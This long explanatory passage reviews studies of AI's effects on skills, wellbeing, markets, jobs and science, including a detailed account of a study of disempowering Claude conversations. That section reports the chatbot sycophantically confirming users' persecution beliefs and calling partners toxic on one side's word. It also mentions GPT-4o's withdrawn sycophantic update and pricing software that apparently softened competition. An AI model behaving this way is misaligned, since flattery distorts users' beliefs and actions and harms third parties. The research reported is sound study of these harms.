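A developer who looked only at the practice scores would have called both products a success. Asking the students would not have revealed the problem either, because those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. The tutor's result gives some hope that this harm can be prevented, but students who used the tutor did far better in practice without a clear gain in the exam.

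Programmers showed a similar pattern in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by Shen and Tamkin (2026). They had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete tasks with a code library that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz without AI right afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. But the engineers chose how to use it, and more curious ones may both ask for explanations and learn more anyway.

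This trial lasted a single session, so it cannot show whether the engineers would have caught up on the next project. The largest gap was in questions about finding errors in code. If that gap persists, it could affect companies as well as the engineers, because companies increasingly need people who can check what AI has written.

#### The colonoscopy study

The people in these trials were still learning. The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

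In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some dates but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the old rate, the doctors would have found growths in about 39 more of the later patients.

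The study measured something that matters to patients, and it tested doctors without AI. But every clinic received the software, so it was not a randomised trial of exposure to AI, and other changes that winter could have caused the fall in the detection rate. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the study's first period to 1,382 in its second. The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall.

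Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, that other differences between the patients may remain. The study also had no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends examining the bowel while drawing the instrument out. Doctors with nearly twice as many patients may hurry and therefore find less.

In the later period, doctors using the AI software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% they found earlier without it. Trials usually find that such software raises the rate, by about 8 percentage points in one analysis of 20 trials. Perhaps the doctors' attention had declined so much that they performed worse even with AI. Or perhaps fewer of the later patients had adenomas, which would explain some of the apparent loss of skill.

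The change was also surprisingly fast. These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for 28 years on average, and they did only about 39 examinations each with AI in the period analysed. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change so quickly for unrelated reasons, but their experience also makes rapid deskilling hard to believe. A lapse in attention is more plausible than a lost ability. In an earlier experiment that they cite, doctors' eyes moved less around the screen when they used AI. If inattention is the cause, the effect might reverse once doctors know about it, whereas a lost ability would require retraining.

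Later research has not settled the question. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study, and lists seasonal changes and differences between patients among the other possible explanations for its result. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent and reports that a prospective trial, which collected its data as events happened, found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. Researchers are also changing what they measure. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which compares doctors with different levels of experience, counts examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, as Norway's national registry already does. This measure excludes the smallest growths, which make up much of the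 increase in detection with AI.

A stronger study would introduce AI at clinics in random order and compare doctors' unassisted detection rates at clinics that have it and clinics that don't yet, over the same months. Seasonal or national policy changes would then affect both groups. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a good reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but a poor basis for estimating how much skill the average doctor loses.

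Losing a skill is also not always harmful on balance. Few people regret that they can no longer calculate square roots by hand. The loss becomes harmful when the software fails, when a doctor moves to a clinic without it, or when someone has to judge whether the AI is wrong. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes needs them to keep the skill that the software may be weakening.

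### What a month of paid conversation can miss

A month is long enough for novelty to wear off but short for a friendship to lapse or a profession to change. Longer studies usually lack random assignment and lose many participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again, on average a year later. It links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with other people. The study followed real users over a realistic period, but they chose how much to use the service, and almost two thirds did not answer the second survey. If users whose lives had improved were less likely to answer it, the link would look stronger than it is.

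Payment affects how long people keep using the chatbots in these trials. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and 91% of those who began the conversations stayed to the end. This low dropout protects the comparison between groups, but payment prevents the trial from measuring whether people would come back unpaid, which matters most for dependence. Some participants kept talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have dropped, and others might have talked for hours if the trial had let them.

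Recruiting from the general public has a similar drawback, because serious harm to a few vulnerable users would not show up in the average. Researchers cannot ethically make up for this by giving a potentially harmful chatbot to the people most likely to be hurt.

Most of the results on attachment and health are also self-reported. The Turkish students show how wrong people can be about an effect on themselves, and asking participants every week whether they feel sad about leaving a chatbot may lead them to think they should. These trials also did not question participants' friends and partners, so they would have missed any second-order harm, such as to a friend whom a contented user had stopped calling.

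Finally, developers release new models faster than researchers can publish trials. Kirk and colleagues used a 2024 model to collect data in spring 2025 and released their results that December, when most people were using newer systems. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of delay an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed. Studying a trait such as warmth, instead of a product, partly solves this because the trait will also be present in later models. A developer could score a new chatbot's replies for warmth and use the existing curve to estimate the likely effect on users. Someone would first need to repeat the trial with another model, since the whole curve comes from Llama-3.1-70B.

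## What can conversation logs and social media posts reveal?

AI companies hold records of millions of conversations that people had with chatbots for their own reasons, and some users also write publicly about their lives for years. These records show what kinds of risky exchange occur and roughly how often. Trials that pay volunteers to talk to a chatbot for a month cannot show how often things go wrong in ordinary use. But the records are much weaker evidence of how the exchanges affected people, because a log ends when the user closes the chat, and a change in someone's posts can have many causes besides a chatbot.

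### Studying conversations without reading them

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and business plans, so companies have good reason not to let staff browse the logs. No team could read millions of conversations either. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system in which AI models read the conversations for Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In one such conversation, a job seeker might ask Claude to adapt her cover letter for a nursing job.

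1. A model reads the conversation and notes a few attributes, such as its language and the task, while leaving out private details. It might write "user wants a cover letter for a nursing job".
2. Another model turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the notes into clusters. It assigns each note to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the clusters stop changing.
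4. Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model reads a sample of notes from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, such as "Tailor cover letters for job applications".
5. A further model removes clusters whose summaries still contain private information, and analysts browse the rest.

Analysts can study conversation logs without deciding in advance what to look for, which helps with hazards that nobody anticipated. They can also find patterns that are not visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used Clio, its tool for analyzing conversations, to find a network of automated accounts producing spam designed to rank well in search engines, and banned the accounts. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost less than $50.

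To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated about 19,500 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But identifying a topic is easier than judging whether a conversation harmed someone. Analysts may also miss harms that affect only a handful of users, because Clio leaves out clusters below a minimum size. Its privacy protections have no formal guarantee, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of the system, that private details can sometimes leak despite them.

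### Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of harm to use this approach. It analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a chatbot might leave people less able to understand their situation and act on their own values. The paper calls this situational disempowerment, to distinguish it from the gradual loss of human influence over whole societies.

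It can take three forms, which they illustrate with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The chatbot might convince her that the site is scrubland when it is home to endangered species, which distorts her beliefs. It might pressure her into putting economic growth ahead of conservation when those are not her priorities, which distorts her value judgments. Or, if she is short of time and asks it to write her comment to the planners, the comment might misstate her position, which distorts her actions.

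A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential to cause each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make people easier to influence: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a mental health crisis.

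Severe cases were rare. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, though this does not mean that Claude caused the vulnerability. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

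Rates differed widely between topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%. A company that reported only its overall rate could therefore appear to improve just by attracting more programmers.

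In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude seldom made things up and more often agreed too readily with what the user already thought. The user then built on its agreement. In some severe cases, Claude answered elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". The potentially distorted beliefs were most commonly about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In conversations about relationships, Claude sometimes labelled a partner toxic or narcissistic after hearing only the user's side. If the user then leaves, the partner may suffer a second-order harm, but the log won't include the partner's side.

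### From potential to actual harm

These ratings measure the potential for disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or does next. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands an illness. The doctor could use this power to disempower the patient, but a good doctor does not. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message to her sister may regret sending it, or it may be exactly what she wanted to say.

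Some transcripts contain signs that the potential harm occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most of these users still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments.

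Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a likely lower bound, since many people who regret a message will not return to the same chat to say so. But errors by the model doing the rating could push the figures either way. The model could not check the facts, so it could have rated a woman who really was being followed as delusional.

The ratings of potential have a similar problem. In a test on 50 conversations, Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as a human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is adequate for finding broad patterns but not for counting rare events. Of the 110,000 conversations Opus 4.5 rated, it marked about 1,140 as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it had wrongly marked just one in 200 conversations as severe, mistakes would account for almost half of that total. A check on 50 conversations could easily miss an error that rare. The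 screening model also made errors in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the moderate or severe cases in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The comparison between topics is more reliable, because the rating model would have to make very different mistakes about relationships than about software to produce so large a gap.

The study also looked at each conversation separately. Someone might ask in forty different chats whether her husband loves her, and each chat might deserve a rating of "mild" even if together they show that she no longer trusts her own judgment.

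### Why did the rate rise?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers could not measure earlier months in the same way. Instead, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, because the company keeps rated conversations longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment grew over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May.

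New models may not be the cause of a rise in the share of rated conversations that are potentially disempowering, because users choose which conversations to rate and their reasons can change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in January, of which 30 are potentially disempowering and 500 are complaints about broken code. By December, a better model has ended those complaints, so users rate only 500 conversations, 30 of them potentially disempowering. The disempowering share has doubled from 3% to 6%, although these conversations are no more common than before.

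Sharma and colleagues found that a change in subject matter could not fully explain the rise. Users left ratings on more conversations about high-risk topics as the year went on, but the rate also rose within those topics. Perhaps users had grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more troubled people had begun to leave ratings. A new model alone should have caused a sudden jump, but the rise was spread over several months. An A/B test of the old and new models could have isolated the effect of the release.

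Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Their ratings were also more positive than average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but clearly less positive than average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. This suggests that approval falls only after people notice the harm, which fits the case of GPT-4o, where users liked an update that OpenAI had to withdraw. However, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

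A further experiment suggests that training chatbots on human approval may encourage disempowering replies less than the ratings imply. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best. The answers it picked were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest. Training with such a model might therefore neither cause the problem nor fix it, although the prompts were artificial and the model that graded the answers for disempowerment was inconsistent.

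### Connecting conversations to people

Researchers can learn more about users by surveying them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 users about how they saw the chatbot, and used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional engagement in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. The work was a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also included the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. Emotional conversations were rare overall, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. These users were also more likely to say they considered ChatGPT a friend.

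Conversation logs alone could have shown that emotional use was rare, but not that the people who used the chatbot this way felt differently about it. But as in the trial by Fang and colleagues, people chose how much to talk, so the link between heavy use and attachment does not show that the use caused the attachment. People who answer a survey about ChatGPT may also differ from those who ignore it.

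OpenAI also estimated, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so these shares come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though some people may belong to more than one group.

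These figures count people rather than conversations, which makes them more useful for planning help. But OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the results considerably. The figures also cannot be used to estimate how many crises ChatGPT caused without knowing what would have happened in its absence. Some people may have turned to it because they were already in distress, and talking to it may have helped some of them.

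### Before and after joining a Replika forum

Social media posts provide a record of people's lives before they started using a chatbot, which a company's logs lack. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts to study people who talk to Replika, the companion app that Guingrich and Graziano tested in their trial. The study identified users by phrases such as "my Replika" and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum.

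People who seek out an AI companion differ from those who don't, which makes it difficult to compare them. Yuan and colleagues tried to account for this by gathering three comparison groups of Reddit users, who had posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. They used each person's earlier posts to calculate a propensity score, an estimate of how likely someone with that history was to be a Replika user. The score took account of how often people posted, which words they used, and how often they seemed lonely, depressed or suicidal. The researchers then compared people within bands of similar scores. After they dropped extreme scores and bands with too few people, 1,984 Replika users remained.

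The second step, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups that the matching missed:

effect = (Replika users after − Replika users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Subtracting each group's starting level removes any constant difference between them, such as Replika users always being somewhat gloomier than film fans. The method assumes that without Replika the two groups would have changed by the same amount. It fails if something else affects only one group at the same time, such as break-ups that lead people to download Replika and also make them lonely.

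Classifiers then estimated how many of each person's posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. All three rose among Replika users relative to every comparison group. Replika users also wrote more about other people and relationships, which the researchers consider a good sign.

The estimated harm is relative and comes mostly from other people becoming less lonely. On the study's measure, loneliness barely changed among Replika users (+0.03), while it fell in the three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Replika may have kept its users from recovering as the others did, but the matching could also produce this pattern. Suppose Replika users normally express loneliness in 3% of their posts and film fans in 2%. To find matches, researchers pick film fans who reached 3% in the first year, many of whom were lonelier than usual that year. In the second year, those fans return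 to their usual 2% while the Replika users stay at 3%, so the formula gives an effect of one percentage point even though Replika did nothing.

The choice of posts could also make people appear lonelier after joining the Replika forums even if their feelings had not changed. Yuan and colleagues collected each person's entire Reddit history for the two years, which would include their posts in those forums. People discuss loneliness there, and by design none of those posts date from the first year. A person's first forum post also does not show when they started using the app. For example, Replika removed its erotic role-play feature in February 2023, which upset many users and may have prompted some of them to post for the first time.

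Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar trends in the first year, but they acknowledge that their study cannot establish causation. They also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, whose accounts were mixed. One felt that Replika was enough and no longer saw the need for friends. Another had used a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a friend and found that it helped.

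Repeating the analysis without the Replika forums would show how much of the effect remains. Until someone does this, the study gives little reason to doubt the trials that found almost no average effect on loneliness. But it does cover people those trials mostly missed, namely those who chose an AI companion for themselves and kept using it long enough to write about it.

### Who controls the records

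Outsiders can analyse Reddit posts without anyone's permission, but they need a company's help to study its conversation logs. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic when they studied Claude, and they used Anthropic's models for the analysis. They still published unwelcome results, and they released their prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis. But a company can decide which questions to study and whether to publish the answers.

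Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an attempt to share some of that control. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Anthropic ran each one on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. It published the combined results and believes that no AI company had allowed such independent research before. However, the researchers received only summaries of clusters of conversations, and Anthropic paid for the analyses and reviewed every cluster before sharing it. This protects users' privacy but prevents outsiders from checking the summaries against the conversations.

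The company's choice of question can matter as much as access. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) applied the same tool to 250,000 conversations from one week and found that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. That is at most about 25 conversations, so misclassifying a few would change the figure noticeably. The low figure is also reassuring only about direct requests for advice. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. If Claude's answers leaned slightly to one side, the slant would be spread across far more conversations, and a count of requests for recommendations would miss it. Researchers would have to assess the answers as well as count the questions to detect it.

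Most of these studies also leave out business customers. Tamkin and colleagues excluded them because they wanted to study how individuals use Claude, and the 2026 pilot covered only people with individual accounts. The published logs therefore contain the least information about the workplaces where AI might change how firms hire, train and assess people.

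## How can changes in markets, professions and science be traced to AI?

To show that AI has changed a market or a profession, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers estimate it, usually from a place or group that AI reached later or affected less. The evidence that AI caused a change is strongest for petrol prices, fairly good for freelance job applications and questions on a programming forum, and weaker for young people's jobs and the range of topics scientists study.

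### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing a market before and after AI arrived can't separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed in the meantime. Comparing adopters with non-adopters is also unreliable, because the reason for adopting AI may itself affect the outcome. For example, a firm that buys hiring software because it is growing will hire more people afterwards, whether or not the software works.

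Drug trials avoid these problems by assigning the treatment at random. In a market, randomisation often fails because treating one person changes the outcomes of people in the comparison group, an effect called interference. Suppose 100 applicants compete for ten jobs, and a randomly chosen half get a tool that writes cover letters. Applicants with the tool win seven of the jobs and the rest win three, so the tool seems to raise an applicant's chances from 6% to 14%. But there are only ten jobs, so if everyone had the tool, the average chance would be 10%, the same as if no one had it.

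Interference can also hide a harm completely. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants are especially able, and each used to have a 40% chance of being chosen because their letters stood out. Once half of all letters are machine-written, employers ignore letters and choose at random. An able applicant's chance falls from 40% to 10% whether or not she uses the tool, so the experiment shows no difference between able applicants with the tool and those without it.

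The usual remedy is to compare whole markets instead of individuals. If the tool is available in one city and not in another, outcomes for applicants in the second city can show what would have happened in the first without it, provided that few people apply for jobs in both. This method requires data from many cities, because each city counts as only one observation, however many applicants live there.

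### Difference-in-differences with staggered adoption

Researchers usually compare markets using difference-in-differences, the method Yuan and colleagues used for Replika users. They subtract the change in a market that did not adopt the technology from the change in one that did. In this invented example, two freelance platforms introduce a letter-writing tool a year apart, and the figures are the share of jobs that workers complete successfully.

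| Platform | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (tool from January 2024) | 80% | 77% | 72% |
| South (tool from January 2025) | 70% | 69% | 66% |

In 2024, completion fell by 3 points on North and 1 point on South, so the estimated effect of the tool is −2 points. The estimate again relies on the assumption, which economists call parallel trends, that completion would have changed by the same amount on both platforms without the tool. Researchers can check whether the platforms moved together before 2024, but not whether they would have continued to without the tool.

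When many markets adopt AI at different times, researchers can repeat the comparison in each one. A single fall in completion might coincide with a recession, but coincidence is a less likely explanation for ten falls that each follow a different adoption date.

Staggered adoption can also mislead, because a market that has already adopted a tool is a poor comparison unless the tool's effect there has settled. Suppose an analyst estimates the effect on South in 2025 by comparing it with North, whose tool did not change that year. Completion fell by 3 points on South and 5 on North, so the tool appears to have raised completion on South by 2 points. In fact, it lowered completion on both platforms, and the effect on North was still growing. The analyst needs a third platform that still has no tool, but places without AI are becoming hard to find.

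### Petrol stations that adopted together

In 2017, software that sets prices automatically became widely available to German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from the prices. They looked for structural breaks, the dates of abrupt changes in a station's behaviour, in measures typical of algorithmic pricing. For instance, a station that suddenly began changing its prices far more often would be a likely adopter. Most breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

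Stations might also adopt the software because their local business is changing. The researchers therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters as an instrument, which is something that affects whether the station adopts but should not affect its margins in any other way. A head office that introduces software across a whole chain is probably not responding to conditions at any one station.

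Adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it, as Assad and colleagues had reported in a 2020 version of the paper. Software that merely forecast demand better should also have helped stations without competitors, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. The harm to drivers is emergent because a test at only one station of a pair would have found no increase in margins.

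Another explanation, that head offices changed something else at the same time, such as their general pricing policy, seems unlikely because that change would also have to raise margins only where a competitor had made it too. It is less clear how the software raised margins. The programs may have learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable, as pricing agents have done in simulations, or competitors may have coordinated through a shared supplier, a possibility that Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss. They conclude only that adoption may have softened competition. A regulator would need to know which of these happened, because the law generally treats an agreement between competitors differently from prices that rise without one.

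### Job applications after ChatGPT

No such comparison is possible for AI-written job applications, because freelancers everywhere could use ChatGPT soon after its release on November 30, 2022. Galdin and Silbert instead compared one platform, Freelancer.com, before and after that date. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

A language model scored how well each application was tailored to the job, using nine questions such as whether it showed that the worker had read the advertisement. The platform's click records showed how long the worker had spent on the application. Before ChatGPT's release, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. High scores reflected effort and predicted that the worker would complete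 the job. After the release, employers were willing to pay much less for a high score, and it no longer predicted completion. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took less time tended to score higher.

Crowding could explain some of this. The average job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29, and the share from people who had never been hired on the platform rose from 13% to 21%. An employer with 63 letters may read each one less carefully and so respond less to a good one, even if letters are as informative as before. But crowding does not easily explain why a good letter stopped predicting good work.

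Galdin and Silbert removed the letters from a model of the market before ChatGPT and left everything else the same. From this simulation, they estimate that employers would hire fewer of the most able workers and more of the least able. Wages would fall by 5% and workers would lose 4% of their surplus, while employers would gain slightly. The simulation isolates the effect of losing letters as a signal of ability, which no before-and-after comparison could do, but it assumes that letters become worthless and that employers find no new way to judge ability, such as a short paid test.

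In the real data, the share of advertised jobs that led to a hire was 97% of its earlier level, and the completion rate was 99% of its earlier level. Someone who monitored only these rates would have thought the market was healthy. There is good evidence that letters lost their value, at least for small coding jobs, but the evidence on who lost work as a result still depends on the model.

### Fewer questions in public

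When programmers ask ChatGPT for help instead of posting on the public forum Stack Overflow, other people can't look up the answers later. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) compared Stack Overflow with similar forums in Russia and China, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then less good at. Using a difference-in-differences model, they estimated that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to these forums.

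If ChatGPT also drew people away from the comparison forums, the estimate is too low. For example, if those forums lost 5% of their posts to ChatGPT, the true fall on Stack Overflow would be about 20%.

An error in the other direction is also possible, because technology companies cut jobs and hiring around the time ChatGPT appeared, and programmers with less work ask fewer questions. This would have affected Stack Overflow more than a mathematics forum. But the results also suggest that ChatGPT replaced the site more for programming languages on which it had more training data, and an industry slump would not obviously produce that pattern. Stack Overflow publishes its archive, so other researchers can test such explanations. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) draws on the same archive.

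The size of a fall in posts does not necessarily match the size of the harm. People who got a quick answer from ChatGPT were presumably glad of it, and a missing question matters little if somebody had already asked it. The fall harms people who search for an answer that nobody has posted, and perhaps later AI models, which would have less human writing to learn from. To estimate this harm, researchers would have to count the new problems that no longer get a public answer, which weekly post totals do not measure.

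### Young workers in exposed occupations

Researchers disagree most about whether AI has reduced employment among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, a US payroll processor. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

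Because the records do not show which employers use AI, the researchers divide occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations employ 19% fewer young people than they would if that employment had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers, and the change comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more young people leaving.

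The 19% can be mistaken for the fall in total employment in this age group, which was only about 2% because growth elsewhere made up for most of the decline. Interference also inflates the 19% if young people who would have taken exposed jobs take other jobs instead. Suppose exposed occupations and other occupations each employ 100 young people, and five move from the exposed occupations to the others. The exposed occupations then employ 95 young people, 9.5% fewer than the 105 in the others, although they lost only 5% and nobody is out of work.

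Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table compares young people's employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
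| All three | −8.0 (not significant) |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, but it is unclear whether the lower figure is more accurate. It is if something unrelated to AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, has made employers less keen on recent graduates. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

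Some of the change also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain and had occurred by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. AI is an obvious possible explanation for the remaining 17 points, but the decline was already under way and could have continued for other reasons.

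National data raise a more serious doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the decline may be real among ADP's clients but much smaller elsewhere.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that Johnston and Makridis found employment rising in sectors more exposed to AI. It also reports that Tucker found less hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though part of that decline may have begun earlier. Both findings can be true, since an industry can grow while hiring fewer beginners. The lab later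 reported that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found a decline in junior employment, and SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy, reports similar effects on hiring in the United Kingdom.

The dispute with Lambert and Schindler is harder to resolve. They find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI, perhaps because young people are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as their payroll records allowed and still found a link with AI. Lambert and Schindler had used online profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records.

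The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment is the kind of job affected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly have the model do the task from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell by about 10% for each additional standard deviation of the first kind of use, and did not fall with the second. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously cause this difference.

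Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not may fail to isolate AI's effects. Adopters may differ from other firms to begin with, and surveys measure adoption poorly. AI may also affect firms that have not adopted it, which would change the comparison group. Such a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt AI later, or lose business to a competitor that already has.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly call their results descriptive and say that they do not estimate the causal effect of AI. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has clearly fallen behind in these firms, and AI plausibly caused part of the gap. Nobody yet knows how much, so the 19% should not be counted as jobs lost to AI.

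### The range of topics in science

A scientist who uses AI may benefit from it while science as a whole becomes less varied. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million articles from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*). Using a language model to screen titles and abstracts, they identified about 311,000 articles (0.75%) that used AI methods.

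The researchers then turned each article into an embedding and measured the diameter of the space that batches of articles covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for articles that used AI. Articles that cited a given AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular subject without building on each other's results. Individual scientists have little reason to avoid AI, since those who use it publish three times as many papers and receive almost five times as many citations.

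The paper compares articles that use AI with articles that do not, which does not support its summary's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". Testing that claim would require comparing science with AI to science without it. If eight geologists in a thousand use AI and all of them study earthquakes, their papers will cover a narrow range, but geology as a whole loses a topic only if none of the other 992 studies it.

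The scientists' choice of subject is another possible cause. Hao and colleagues found that AI is used most where data are plentiful, and those subjects may already have been close together. Articles that use the same methods also share vocabulary, which could bring their embeddings closer even when they study different things. Most of the data predate the wide use of language models, and the researchers call their results for generative AI preliminary. They also say they cannot fully identify cause and effect.

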